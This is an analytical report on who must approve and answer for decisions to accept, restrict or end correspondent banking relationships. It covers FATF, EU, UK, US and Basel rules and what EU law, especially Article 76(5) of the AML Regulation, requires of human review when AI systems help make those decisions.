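# Human sign-off and named accountability for AI-assisted decisions in correspondent banking

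## Correspondent banking and the decisions that open, limit or end a relationship

In correspondent banking, one bank, the correspondent, holds an account for another, the respondent, and makes payments on its behalf. This lets the respondent offer its customers payments in currencies and to destinations that it cannot reach alone. Most cross-border payments go through such accounts, according to the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A correspondent can choose which respondents to accept, restrict or drop, and the international standard against money laundering calls for senior management to approve at least the decision to accept one. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prepare parts of the checks behind these decisions and can recommend an outcome.

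### A payment from Tonga to Hong Kong

Suppose an importer in Tonga, who banks with a small local bank, owes a supplier in Hong Kong 20,000 US dollars. Dollars ultimately settle on the books of US banks (EnterpriseAM, *How correspondent banking works*, 2026), so the local bank needs an account at one of them and keeps a dollar balance with a correspondent in New York. The Tongan bank records that balance as its nostro account (our account at your bank), and the New York bank records it as a vostro account (your account at our bank).

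The Tongan bank takes the money from the importer's account and sends the New York bank an instruction over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks share. The New York bank debits the Tongan bank's dollar balance. If the supplier's bank in Hong Kong also has an account with the New York bank, the New York bank credits that account, and the Hong Kong bank pays the supplier. Otherwise the money has to pass through another correspondent, sometimes several.

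The New York bank can read the amount, the names of payer and payee, and the banks on either side in the payment instruction. Over the months it can also see how much the Tongan bank sends, and where. But it has never dealt with the importer. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks that themselves act as correspondents, concedes in *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022) that a correspondent typically has no direct relationship with the parties behind a payment and can neither verify who they are nor fully understand the transaction.

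The company named on a payment instruction may also be a front for another party. Mint's *How billions in Iranian money passes through US banks*, a Wall Street Journal report of September 2026, describes an Iranian engineering firm that ordered 150,000 circuit boards and sensors from a Chinese supplier. The supplier invoiced $650,000, payable through a clearing bank in New York. An Iranian bank cannot send dollars through New York, so a shell company would likely have had to pay, using a foreign bank that had a US correspondent. Whether anyone paid the invoice is unclear. If the payment had gone through, the New York bank would presumably have seen a trading company buying electronics.

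Information can also be lost between banks. The Australian bank Westpac agreed to pay A$1.3 billion for breaching anti-money laundering law. Islands Business (2023) reported that the breaches included failing to pass on information about the source of funds to other banks in the transfer chain, which needed it to manage their own risks.

The New York bank does not have to investigate the importer to close this gap. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the inter-governmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering, states in its *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) that correspondents have no duty to perform due diligence on their customers' customers. When its monitoring flags a payment, the correspondent asks the respondent how long it has known the customer, where the funds came from and what goods are being traded. In practice, it asks after the payment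 has completed. The correspondent therefore relies on the Tongan bank's knowledge of the importer, and its main protection is its judgement of the Tongan bank.

### When others use the account

That judgement is harder in a nested relationship, where the respondent passes the service on to other banks, whose customers then reach the correspondent through two banks. Such a relationship can be ordinary, as in the Wolfsberg Group's example of a regional savings bank that serves the local savings banks in its area. The correspondent should learn what types of bank the respondent serves, where they operate and how far the respondent examines their controls. FATF adds that the correspondent should have ways to detect nested relationships that the respondent has not disclosed. This matters because a bank that no correspondent would accept directly has a reason to gain access through another bank.

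With a payable-through account, the respondent's customers use the correspondent account directly, for instance by writing cheques on it. The correspondent has to be able to identify the ultimate user. It also needs to be satisfied that the respondent has checked every customer with direct access and can provide the details on request.

### The life of a relationship

A relationship starts with an application, in which the respondent explains what it wants the account for. Under the FATF guidance, the correspondent should find out which types of customer the respondent plans to serve, whether it will offer nested access, what volume and value of payments it expects, and which of these the respondent itself considers high risk. The correspondent later compares actual traffic with these answers.

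Staff then build the due diligence file. They identify the respondent and its owners and confirm that it is not a shell bank, which is a bank that has no physical presence in the country where it is incorporated and does not belong to a supervised group. They look into its reputation, the quality of its supervision and any past investigation. They also assess its financial crime controls, including whether an independent auditor tests them. For a riskier respondent, they may also interview its compliance officers and visit the bank.

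Much of the file comes from the respondent. The standard form is the Wolfsberg Correspondent Bank Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ), in which a respondent describes its policies and practices against financial crime. Using a common form saves respondents from completing a different one for each correspondent and makes their answers easier to compare, but the answers are still self-reported. FATF says the questionnaire can be a starting point and wants the correspondent to verify what the respondent tells it, using sources such as company registries, enforcement databases, country assessments and reputable newspapers. The Wolfsberg Group also tells correspondents to compare, at later reviews, what the respondent said about its controls with how they work in practice.

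The correspondent derives a risk rating from the file. The rating depends on geography, ownership, products, customer base and regulatory history, but there is no agreed formula for combining them. FATF declined to draw up a conclusive list of high-risk relationships because it feared that a list would encourage box-ticking and, with it, de-risking. De-risking is the practice of dropping whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it.

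The Pacific Islands Forum's *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* (2023), a study by World Bank staff and consultants, shows how a risk rating can go wrong. FATF treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In the Pacific islands, the threat from crime is generally low. Vulnerability is rated high because assessors measure it largely by how well a country has implemented the FATF standards, and small administrations score badly. Consequence is also rated high because assessors treat terrorist financing as equally serious whether it involves 100 dollars or a million. A small country with little crime can therefore be rated high-risk. Every input to such a rating may be accurate, so an approver who only checks the facts in the file will find nothing wrong with it.

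Once senior management approves the relationship, the correspondent opens the account and begins monitoring it. It screens payments against sanctions lists and watches for traffic that departs from the expected pattern. The results go into the respondent's file, and repeated alerts or unanswered questions can change its risk rating. The correspondent also reviews the relationship periodically, more often for riskier respondents. Events such as bad press about financial crime or escalations over unusual activity trigger an earlier review.

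After a review, the correspondent can keep the respondent, drop it, or continue the relationship with restrictions, such as refusing a certain type of transaction. The Wolfsberg Group recommends avoiding relationships with shell banks, unlicensed or unregulated institutions, respondents about whom due diligence raises significant, unresolvable concerns, and respondents that have inadequate controls and make no convincing commitment to fix them. In its current guidelines, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), the Basel Committee, the international committee of banking supervisors, expects each bank to define in advance when it would refuse or end a relationship. Banks also end relationships for reasons unrelated to a review. FATF cites a 2016 industry survey in which some banks did so solely on the basis of profits.

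The work falls to three groups, known as the three lines of defence. In the Basel Committee's scheme, the first line is the business units, where the people who deal with the customer must identify, assess and control the risks of their own business. The second line includes the officer in charge of anti-money laundering, who tests samples of the work, reports material failures to senior management or the board, and should have no conflicting business responsibilities. Internal audit is the third line and independently evaluates the other two. In a correspondent bank, the team that earns revenue from a respondent is therefore also the first to judge it, which is the main reason for having the second line.

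### What a wrong decision costs

A correspondent that accepts or keeps the wrong respondent may move money for criminals or sanctioned states. *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes such a case. It concerns the five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank. The branches had access to dollars through three direct relationships with US institutions. FinCEN identified 103 potential front companies for Iranian shadow banking that had moved about $1.8 billion through accounts at the branches between January 2024 and June 2026. It proposed barring US institutions from holding correspondent accounts for the branches and requiring them to take reasonable steps against payments from the branches that arrive through another foreign bank's account.

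FinCEN considered imposing conditions, the official equivalent of a restriction, but rejected them because it judged the branches' controls inadequate. It assumed that some of the branches' business was legitimate but admitted it had limited insight into how much. FinCEN's claims are allegations, and American Banker's *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr* points to the word "potential" and notes that no court has ruled on them. The National's *Banque Misr branches in Emirates conducting business as usual* (2026) reports that the UAE and Egyptian central banks both said the branches were operating normally, and that the UAE central bank announced a special examination of them.

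Losing dollar access, or even the prospect of it, can destroy a respondent. When FinCEN proposed the same measure against the Latvian bank ABLV in 2018, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and ten days later the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail, according to EnterpriseAM. A correspondent's private decision to exit involves no public accusation, so ABLV is an extreme case, but it suggests how a mistaken exit could harm a bank with no second dollar account.

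Many correspondent relationships have ended. Banks worldwide had roughly 30 per cent fewer of them in 2022 than in 2011, and the last year of that period saw a drop of 4 per cent, according to BIS data cited in Michael Davies's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023), in the Reserve Bank of Australia's Bulletin. Over those years the volume of payments through the network rose by 61 per cent and their value by 37 per cent. The official annual series ends with the 2022 data, which fulfilled the commitment by the CPMI and SWIFT to publish it. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) explains that active correspondents are counted separately for each corridor, meaning payments from one country to another, so a bank that is active in several corridors counts several times.

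A global fall of that size need not do much harm where relationships are plentiful, and in CPMI's *New correspondent banking data*, an earlier release in the series, most jurisdictions still had more than 100 active ones. The fall matters more in places that started with few. Davies reports that the number of active correspondents in the South Pacific fell by about 60 per cent, and that the fall in relationships ranged from 49 per cent in Tonga to 78 per cent in Timor-Leste. In the Solomon Islands, relationships fell by 57 per cent while the annual value of transactions rose more than sevenfold, so a lack of payments cannot explain the fall there. Two small Tongan banks lost their US dollar accounts altogether. In that position, the importer's bank could not send the 20,000 dollars itself.

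None of the countries in Davies's study had lost access to cross-border payments as a whole, but anecdotal evidence suggests that the remaining relationships cost more and may exclude certain customers or transactions. Davies also warns of more expensive remittances and of customers turning to cash couriers or informal networks, which no bank monitors. The econometric work for the Pacific Islands Forum found evidence that the decline in correspondent relationships had affected exports. According to a paper that the blogger kiffmeister (2026) presents in *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261008)*, losing correspondents threatens the circulation of money at home as well as payments abroad in the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Palau and Timor-Leste, which use the dollar as their own currency.

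The two kinds of error harm different parties. A wrongly accepted respondent can bring the correspondent penalties and bad publicity. A wrong exit mostly harms the respondent and its customers, who have no say in the decision, and the correspondent may never learn that it was wrong. FATF lists liability and the size of penalties among the drivers of de-risking, as one would expect if banks mainly weigh their own losses. Revenue, however, can be a reason to keep a respondent. Correspondent services can be very profitable for US institutions, as Mint reports, but the Pacific study found that they are often unprofitable on their own. A bank that follows its own interest may therefore keep a large, doubtful respondent and drop a small, harmless one.

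Software that drafts the file or proposes a rating relies on the same incomplete information as the bank's staff, and it can overstate or understate the risk. There is little public evidence of how well such systems perform in correspondent banking. Banks can still use them, but a person has to decide on each recommendation to accept, restrict or exit a relationship before it takes effect. That leaves the question of who makes the decision and who answers for it.

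## Who must approve entry, restriction and exit

Most anti-money laundering rules require senior management approval before a correspondent accepts a new respondent, but few specify who must approve a restriction or an exit. Under many of these rules, a junior analyst could end a relationship that a senior manager had to approve. The rules apply whether an analyst or software prepared the file, so they also set the minimum for AI-assisted decisions.

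### Entry

Under FATF's Recommendation 13 (text published by CFATF, its Caribbean counterpart), countries should require banks that offer cross-border correspondent services to obtain senior management's approval before establishing a relationship. This is one of five duties that the recommendation adds to ordinary customer checks. The others cover due diligence and the division of responsibilities between the two banks.

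Recommendation 13 does not define senior management or specify how many people must approve, or what they must have read before they do. It binds banks only as far as national law adopts it.

In the European Union, Article 19 of Directive 2015/849 currently requires member states to make their banks obtain senior management approval before establishing new correspondent relationships with institutions outside the Union. From 10 July 2027, Article 36 of Regulation 2024/1624 (*Specific enhanced due diligence measures for cross-border correspondent relationships*) will impose the same approval requirement on banks directly. Regulation 34 of the United Kingdom's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also requires this approval for respondents outside the United Kingdom.

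Bahrain's central bank has a similar rule. In the version reproduced in Thomson Reuters' *Enhanced Due Diligence for Correspondent Banking Relationships*, a bank needs senior management approval and a signed statement of each side's responsibilities before it opens the relationship. That version is probably old, since it refers to an edition of the FATF standard that FATF replaced in 2012.

The new EU regulation also defines senior management. The term covers the members of the management body in its management function, broadly the bank's executives, as well as "officers and employees with sufficient knowledge" of the bank's exposure to money laundering and terrorist financing and "sufficient seniority to take decisions affecting its risk exposure". An officer or employee must meet both conditions, so a compliance analyst who knows the risks but cannot commit the bank to them does not qualify.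 On a plain reading, the executives on the management body qualify without any test of knowledge.

The Basel Committee's guidelines also call for senior management to approve entry, but the Committee uses the term more narrowly, to mean a core group of individuals who answer to the board for the bank's day-to-day management. A regional head of correspondent banking might therefore be senior enough under the EU definition but not under Basel's. The EU definition allows someone who knows the respondent to make the decision. Basel's reserves it for people closer to the board, who are probably less familiar with the case and will depend more on the file, which is a weakness if software wrote the file and made a mistake in it.

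Both EU texts apply only to respondents outside the Union. A French bank that opens a euro account for a Latvian bank does not need senior approval under Article 36, although its own policy may require it. The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022) reject this exemption and advise a bank that clears euros for banks in other member states to treat those banks as foreign respondents, because national rules and the strength of enforcement still vary within the Union. The Principles also cover accounts that a bank provides to its own branches and subsidiaries.

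The New York bank that holds the Tongan bank's dollars is subject to a different rule, section 1010.610 of the US federal regulations on money and finance, which is part of the U.S. Treasury's *Special Due Diligence for Correspondent Accounts and Private Banking Accounts*. As it stood in May 2025, the section required the bank to have a due diligence programme that assessed the money laundering risk of each foreign correspondent account, applied controls that fitted the risk, and periodically checked whether activity on the account matched its expected purpose. It did not require anyone, senior or otherwise, to approve an account. For a few classes of foreign bank, such as those with an offshore licence, the section added closer scrutiny of the account and questions about nested relationships and private owners, but it did not require senior approval even for these banks.

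The same section requires the bank's programme to include procedures for cases in which it cannot carry out due diligence properly. These must cover when the bank should refuse to open the account, suspend transactions, file a suspicious activity report or close the account. The section lets the bank decide who takes these steps.

US examiners use a manual that includes the FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*. The FFIEC is the council through which the federal banking agencies coordinate their examinations. The manual lists an approval process as something a bank's account-opening procedures may include. It also suggests that examiners review the responsibilities, authority and independence of the staff who open, review and close accounts. A New York bank does not violate section 1010.610 merely by accepting a respondent without senior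 approval, but it may violate its own policy and may have to persuade an examiner that its controls are still adequate. A Frankfurt bank that opened a euro account for the same Tongan respondent without senior approval would break the law.

Banks that operate under several legal systems can use the Wolfsberg principles on matters the law does not settle. Under the principles, a bank's policies should make specified personnel, who must have relevant experience and training, responsible for compliance in its correspondent business. The bank should also consider setting up a formal governance body, with members from the first and second lines of defence, to oversee onboarding, monitoring and escalations. For higher-risk respondents, the principles require a higher level of approval at onboarding, given by the first line.

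A more senior first-line manager can take a wider view than the relationship manager, but may also be responsible for a larger revenue target. An independent view has to come from the second-line members of the governance body, which the principles only ask banks to consider. A correspondent could therefore follow the principles and still let the business approve its own riskiest respondents, subject to a later independent review of compliance. The board, or a similarly senior group, does set an outer limit by approving the bank's risk appetite, which sets out the types of party and activity that the bank prohibits or restricts.

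### Restriction

Correspondents often restrict a relationship to avoid exiting it. If bad press appears about a respondent's owners, for instance, FATF suggests that the correspondent could limit its services while the respondent explains itself or repairs its controls. FATF also wants the correspondent to raise its concerns at senior management level and to state what the respondent must do to keep the relationship. Senior managers must at least know about the case to have that conversation, but FATF does not ask them to approve the restriction.

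Neither Recommendation 13 nor Article 36 requires approval for restrictions, and section 1010.610 leaves the matter to the bank's own procedures. Under the Basel guidelines, the correspondent should review an existing relationship when significant money laundering or terrorist financing risk factors emerge. The decision to continue with additional risk mitigation, or to terminate, "should be escalated to senior management". The guidelines list limiting services, monitoring payments in real time, testing samples of transactions and visiting the respondent as measures to consider before withdrawing, so even a fairly mild response may have to go to senior management.

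The wording is weaker than for entry, which senior management should approve. "Escalated" could mean that senior management decides, or only that it learns of the decision. The first reading is more natural, because elsewhere the guidelines describe escalating a suspicious relationship to someone who decides how to handle it.

A more serious limitation is that the guidelines do not call for escalation if a review concludes that nothing needs to change. There may be no review at all if nobody recognises a significant risk factor. If a system wrongly recommends no action, the bank may therefore keep a bad respondent without any senior manager seeing the file. Under the guidelines, senior management should hear regularly about high-risk relationships, but that only helps if the bank has already rated the respondent as high-risk.

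Restrictions also vary greatly in their effect. Suppose the New York bank stops processing payments for the Tongan bank's customers and handles only the Tongan bank's own transactions. The account stays open, but the importer can no longer use it to pay the supplier in Hong Kong, which is as bad for the importer as an exit. If the New York bank requires senior approval for every exit but not for restrictions, it will take more care over closing an unused account than over imposing this restriction. It would make more sense to set the level of approval by what the respondent stands to lose.

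A restriction can take effect without anyone approving it. FATF treats refusing a single transaction as an option short of termination, and screening software may stop payments every day. If the software stops nearly every payment of one type from one respondent, that respondent has lost the service. The bank will notice only if someone tracks each respondent's refused payments over time.

In its *Risk Management Guidance on Foreign Correspondent Banking* (2016), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, suggests that a bank imposing a restriction make sure it has good grounds for the restriction, can apply it in a way that reduces the risk, and has a means of telling the respondent. An approver could ask for confirmation of all three before signing. If the payment system cannot enforce the restriction, the bank still has the original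 risk, but its records show that the risk was reduced.

### Exits that the law requires

Sometimes a bank has no choice about an exit, most clearly when an order names the other bank. The US rule *Special measures against Bank of Dandong* forbids US financial institutions to open or maintain a correspondent account for Bank of Dandong, a Chinese bank. They must also take reasonable steps not to process transactions involving Bank of Dandong through another foreign bank's account.

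Nobody at the correspondent may decide to keep such an account, so asking a senior manager whether to close it would only delay the closure. A second person can still usefully check that staff have identified the right bank, found all its accounts and dealt with payments that arrive through other banks. FinCEN's measure against the UAE branches of Banque Misr does not require banks to close accounts while it remains a proposal. A US bank that drops the branches before a final order should treat that as its own decision.

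Recommendation 13 also calls on countries to prohibit new and existing relationships with shell banks. If a respondent is a shell bank, the outcome is fixed, but someone has to establish that it is one, and that can require judgement. FATF's definition does not count a local agent or a few low-level staff as a physical presence, because the bank's real management must be in the country. Under the Basel guidelines, a correspondent should not accept a respondent unless it is satisfied that the respondent is not a shell bank.

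Failed due diligence is harder to classify. Under CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, which gives the text of FATF's general standard on customer checks, a bank that cannot carry out the required checks should not open the account or should terminate the relationship, and should consider filing a suspicious transaction report. FATF's guidance on correspondent banking states the duty more broadly, saying that a bank must terminate the relationship if it cannot manage the risks it has identified.

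These two grounds call for different kinds of approval. Whether the respondent has named its owners is mostly a question of fact, while deciding that a risk is unmanageable is a judgement that depends partly on how much the bank is willing to spend on managing it. Whoever makes that judgement effectively decides on the exit, even if the file presents it as a legal obligation. An approver therefore needs to know which ground applies. If software has marked the due diligence as incomplete, the approver also needs to know whether the respondent failed to provide a document or the software failed to find it.

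### Exits that the bank chooses

The contrast between entry and discretionary exit is clearest in the new EU regulation, which covers both in one article. Article 36(1) requires senior management approval before a bank establishes a new relationship. Article 36(2) requires a bank that ends a relationship for reasons of anti-money laundering policy to document its decision, but sets no rule on who must make or approve it. Article 76 requires meaningful human intervention in AI-assisted decisions. Article 36(2) also does not cover exits for commercial reasons, so a bank that drops a respondent partly because of risk and partly because the account loses money could record only the commercial reason and avoid the duty to document its decision.

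Other rules cover exit even less. Article 19 of the current directive does not mention it. Recommendation 13, UK Regulation 34 and the Bahraini rule address it only through the ban on shell banks. The Wolfsberg principles specify a level of approval only for onboarding. The Basel guidelines come closest to treating entry and exit alike, but they require escalation to senior management only after a review prompted by significant financial crime risks. A purely commercial exit therefore falls outside this provision too.

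In the United States, by contrast, supervisory guidance on exit is more detailed than the law on approving entry. The OCC expects banks to escalate recommendations for closure to "appropriate levels of management". As a best practice, it also wants them to report closure decisions regularly to senior management. It does not require senior approval, and it notes that its guidance creates no new legal requirements.

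The OCC is more specific about what senior managers need to know. It suggests telling them whether closures would reduce access to financial services for a whole group of customers or a whole region, whether the respondent has relationships with other US banks, and whether a restriction would control the risk with less harm. For the Tongan bank, the question about other US banks could matter most, because losing one of several dollar accounts is very different from losing the only one. The OCC also suggests that an oversight committee, or something similar, review whether recommendations to close accounts are appropriate, and that banks keep a clear audit trail of the reasons and the method.

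Much of this guidance is a response to de-risking. FATF says a correspondent should assess the particular respondent before restricting or ending a relationship. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2016), an international body that monitors the global financial system, describes de-risking as contrary to the FATF Recommendations. In a January 2022 opinion, the European Banking Authority similarly warned that dropping entire categories of customers can be a sign of ineffective risk management. FATF also describes a "cascade" effect, in which respondents close the accounts of their own riskiest customers to keep their correspondent.

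De-risking can be hard to recognise from a single file. Suppose a correspondent reviews eight respondents in one region, and each file gives individual reasons for an exit, such as weak supervision, low volumes or slow replies to questions. An approver could reasonably sign all eight exits and so take the correspondent out of the region. This is more likely if the same model scores all eight respondents, since an overstated country risk would skew every score the same way. Somebody has to review the exits together, and a senior manager or committee is better placed to do so than the analysts who handle individual cases.

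The respondent may also have information that changes the decision. The OCC suggests that a bank explain its concerns and let the respondent reply before it makes a final decision. If the senior manager approves the exit before the respondent replies, the reply is unlikely to make much difference. However, the explanation may have to be vague because the bank must not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. After the decision, FATF and the OCC want the bank to consider giving the respondent time to find another correspondent. Under the Basel guidelines, banks should put notice periods for restrictions and exits into their contracts, and respondents should consider keeping more than one correspondent account.

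### Whether an exit needs an equally senior approver

The main argument for equal seniority is that the respondent and its customers bear most of the harm from a mistaken exit. The correspondent loses little, so its staff have little reason of their own to avoid the mistake. Senior approval at least obliges someone with authority to consider that harm.

Unequal requirements may also shrink the network over time. If a bank drops a respondent by mistake and later wants it back, it has to repeat the due diligence and obtain senior approval again, although it needed neither to end the relationship. Even if staff make mistakes equally often in both directions, mistaken exits will be harder to reverse.

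The most obvious objection to requiring sign-off is that it takes time. When a bank has found what looks like terrorist financing, every day spent waiting for a signature may let more payments through. The OCC accepts that giving the respondent advance notice of a closure can expose the bank to greater risk in such cases. Slow internal approval could cause the same problem.

A bank can stop payments without ending the relationship. Section 1010.610 lists suspending transactions separately from closing the account. A bank could let a duty officer suspend payments at once and leave the decision to exit to a senior manager. The suspension would need a time limit, because a respondent that cannot make payments for weeks has effectively lost its account. Under the Basel guidelines, however, a bank should freeze the funds of a person or entity on a sanctions list without delay and without prior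 notice, so the freeze should not depend on discretionary approval.

Senior managers who are responsible for revenue may also be the wrong people to approve these decisions, because they could block compliance staff from acting against profitable respondents. Under the Basel guidelines, the officer in charge of anti-money laundering should have enough stature and authority to be heard, and procedures should ensure that the bank considers money-laundering concerns objectively at the highest level. A bank could act on this by requiring written reasons from a senior manager who rejects a recommended exit, just as Article 36(2) requires a record when the bank ends a relationship.

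Large international banks typically serve thousands of respondents, according to FATF, and senior managers who have to sign every closure may stop reading the files. Staff could handle some closures by rule, without a senior decision each time. For example, the OCC expects banks to specify how long an account can remain dormant before it becomes subject to closure. Exempting all small accounts from senior approval would be riskier, since an account that earns the correspondent almost nothing may be the respondent's only access to dollars.

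On balance, the arguments favour requiring senior approval for discretionary exits from active accounts and for restrictions with a similar effect, while letting less senior staff suspend payments in an emergency. This conclusion rests on reasoning about incentives, because there appears to be no public evidence on whether senior approval reduces mistaken exits. It also assumes that the senior manager examines the case, because senior approval protects the respondent no better than junior approval if the manager simply accepts the system's recommendation.

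## What laws and guidance on AI require of these decisions

Under most approval rules, a senior manager's signature is enough even if the manager never examined the case. Few rules on AI require more than this in correspondent banking. The most direct is Article 76(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which from 10 July 2027 will require meaningful human intervention in certain AI-assisted decisions about customers. Other EU laws on data protection and AI mainly protect individuals, not companies such as respondent banks. US guidance describes adequate human review in more detail but does not bind banks.

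### What Article 76(5) requires

Article 76(5) permits banks to adopt decisions that result from automated processes, or from processes involving AI systems, on three conditions. The system may process only certain data, a human must intervene in certain decisions, and the customer must be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the outcome. The article also covers partly automated decisions. If an AI system drafts the due diligence file and a manager then decides, the decision arguably results from a process involving AI.

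The system may process only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's customer due diligence chapter (Chapter III). That chapter includes the article on correspondent relationships, so the system may use information about a respondent's ownership, reputation, supervision and controls. The bank's revenue from the account is not due diligence data. A system that used profit as a factor alongside risk when recommending whether to end a relationship would therefore seem to breach the condition, although a manager could still consider profit separately.

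Banks may also receive information from each other through the sharing partnerships that Article 75 allows. Article 75 is in a different chapter, so a strict reading would keep shared information out of the system unless the bank had also obtained it through its own checks. According to one of the regulation's recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles), banks should not rely solely on shared information to start or end a relationship. Banks may share AI-generated information only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight.

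General-purpose language models raise another difficulty because their training data includes text about banks. Suppose a model's recommendation draws on an old scandal at the Tongan bank that appears in the training data but not in the file. The recommendation then depends partly on information that the correspondent did not obtain through due diligence and cannot easily check. Article 76(5) does not settle whether the data limit extends to training data. *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT*, by Roussos and Hajduk, examines the related question of which grounds in EU data protection law allow the training of anti-money laundering systems on personal data.

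A respondent's file usually contains personal data because it names owners and directors. Under Article 76(3), a bank may process data on criminal convictions and offences only if its procedures distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. If an AI summary of press reports described an allegation against a director as a conviction, it would defeat the purpose of those procedures.

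A person must intervene meaningfully in any decision to "enter or refuse to enter into or maintain" a business relationship. The wording is clumsy, but its natural meaning covers decisions to end a relationship as well as to keep one. The same condition applies to decisions to increase or decrease due diligence. A bank would therefore breach it if a model lowered a respondent's risk rating and the bank's software then reduced the checks automatically.

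The condition also covers decisions to maintain a relationship, which partly fills the gap that the Basel guidelines leave when a review recommends no change. But it has no effect if nobody reviews the respondent.

The list does not include restrictions. The article covers refusing an occasional transaction, but that means a transaction outside a continuing relationship, and payments through a correspondent account normally take place within one. Suppose software stopped all payments for the Tongan bank's customers but left the account open. The correspondent could argue that the law did not require anyone to intervene. The Tongan bank could reply that its correspondent had effectively refused to maintain the relationship. The text does not make clear which of them is right.

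The article gives the purpose of meaningful human intervention, which is to ensure the "accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision, but does not define the term. Accuracy and appropriateness are separate tests. A decision to exit a banking relationship based on a small Pacific country's risk rating could be accurate in every fact and still be inappropriate. The approver must also be able to change the outcome, since someone who can only confirm a recommendation cannot ensure that it is right.

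European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions about individuals, last revised in 2018, require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are a reasonable indication of how a European authority might read Article 76(5), although they do not interpret it.

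Article 76(5) does not specify how senior the person must be or how many people must take part. For a new respondent from outside the Union, the bank also needs senior management approval, and a senior manager who examines the case properly can satisfy both requirements. Alternatively, an analyst could perhaps examine the case and a senior manager accept the risk. When the bank ends a relationship, the analyst alone may be enough. Article 76(5) also applies to respondents inside the Union, so a French bank that used AI to decide whether to accept a Latvian bank would need meaningful human intervention but not senior management approval.

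The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity. This condition also covers decisions that do not need human intervention, so a respondent could ask for the reasons for an AI-assisted restriction even if no person had to approve it. The explanation must be of the bank's decision, so a printout of the model's reasoning would not be enough if the manager had acted on other grounds.

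The explanation may contain little detail, because the ban on revealing suspicion reports extends to any analysis of possible money laundering. The article also sets no deadline for a challenge and does not specify who should hear it. It does not require the bank to keep the account open in the meantime, so a respondent with only one euro account could lose its own customers before winning its challenge.

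### Whether the article protects a respondent bank

Article 76 may not apply to decisions about banks. Its heading is "Processing of personal data", and it belongs to a chapter on data protection and record retention. A recital also links automated decisions under the regulation to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which protects natural persons. On this narrow reading, a correspondent could ignore Article 76(5) when it assesses the Tongan bank.

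The wording of paragraph 5, however, suggests that its rights are not limited to individuals, since it gives them to "the customer" without qualification. The regulation's definition of a business relationship, reproduced alongside the article in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), covers continuing commercial relationships between a bank and a customer, which describes a correspondent account well. Paragraph 5 also refers only to "data", although the paragraph before it refers to "personal data". It does mention profiling, which under the GDPR concerns individuals, but only as one example of an automated process.

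The article may also apply if a system processes personal data about a respondent bank's owners or directors, even though the customer who can ask for an explanation is the bank itself.

The broad reading seems better, because headings and recitals can help interpret an EU regulation but cannot override its text. No court appears to have ruled on the point. If the narrow reading prevailed, senior management would still have to approve new respondents from outside the Union, but Article 76(5) would not prevent a fully automated decision to end a relationship. A bank that also serves individuals must build these safeguards anyway, so extending them to respondents should cost it fairly little.

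### What the EU authority has added

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) could resolve some of this uncertainty, but it appears to have issued no guidance on Article 76(5) itself. In June 2026, AMLA (2026) began consulting on draft guidelines for ongoing customer monitoring, which cover keeping customer information up to date and monitoring transactions. AMLA planned to finish them in the fourth quarter, according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships*.

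The draft guidelines allow banks to use AI in monitoring with "effective human oversight, where needed", as quoted by the compliance vendor Zyphe. The words "where needed" give banks discretion that Article 76(5) does not. A bank might rely on them to let software sort alerts without a person checking each one, but not to let it end a relationship, because guidelines cannot remove a condition that the regulation imposes.

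Mondaq's *AMLA Publishes Draft Guidelines On Ongoing Monitoring Under Article 26(5) AMLR* explains that a bank unable to update a customer's information may also temporarily suspend or restrict the customer's transactions before ending the relationship, provided that it manages the risk. Since Article 76(5) does not mention restrictions, software might impose the suspension without the human intervention required to end the relationship.

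On 1 October 2026, AMLA also announced final draft standards on the information that banks must collect and verify about customers, and it has sent them to the European Commission for adoption, according to National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements*. These standards bear less directly on AI tools, but once in force they should clarify which data a system may process under Article 76(5).

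AMLA's draft guidelines on outsourcing followed on 26 November. Arthur Cox's *AMLA Consults On AML Outsourcing, Reliance And Third-Party Arrangements* (2026) reports that they would apply both to providers that perform checks for a bank and to software that supports the bank's own checks. In either case the bank remains responsible for compliance, so a correspondent that buys its due diligence system from a vendor could not defend mistakenly ending a relationship with a respondent bank by blaming the vendor. The consultation is open until 26 February 2027.

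### Why the GDPR and the AI Act hardly apply

Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A respondent bank has no such right because it is not an individual. A director of the bank might have a claim if an automated decision significantly affected them personally, but a decision to close the bank's account is primarily about the bank.

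Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so many decisions fall outside it once a person is involved. The EU's Court of Justice limited this exception in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The case concerned an individual, so it gives a respondent bank no rights, but it suggests that European judges would look beyond the signature to what actually determined the outcome.

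The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, but the Act does not list systems that one bank uses to assess another. A system that recommends whether to keep a respondent bank is therefore unlikely to be high-risk.

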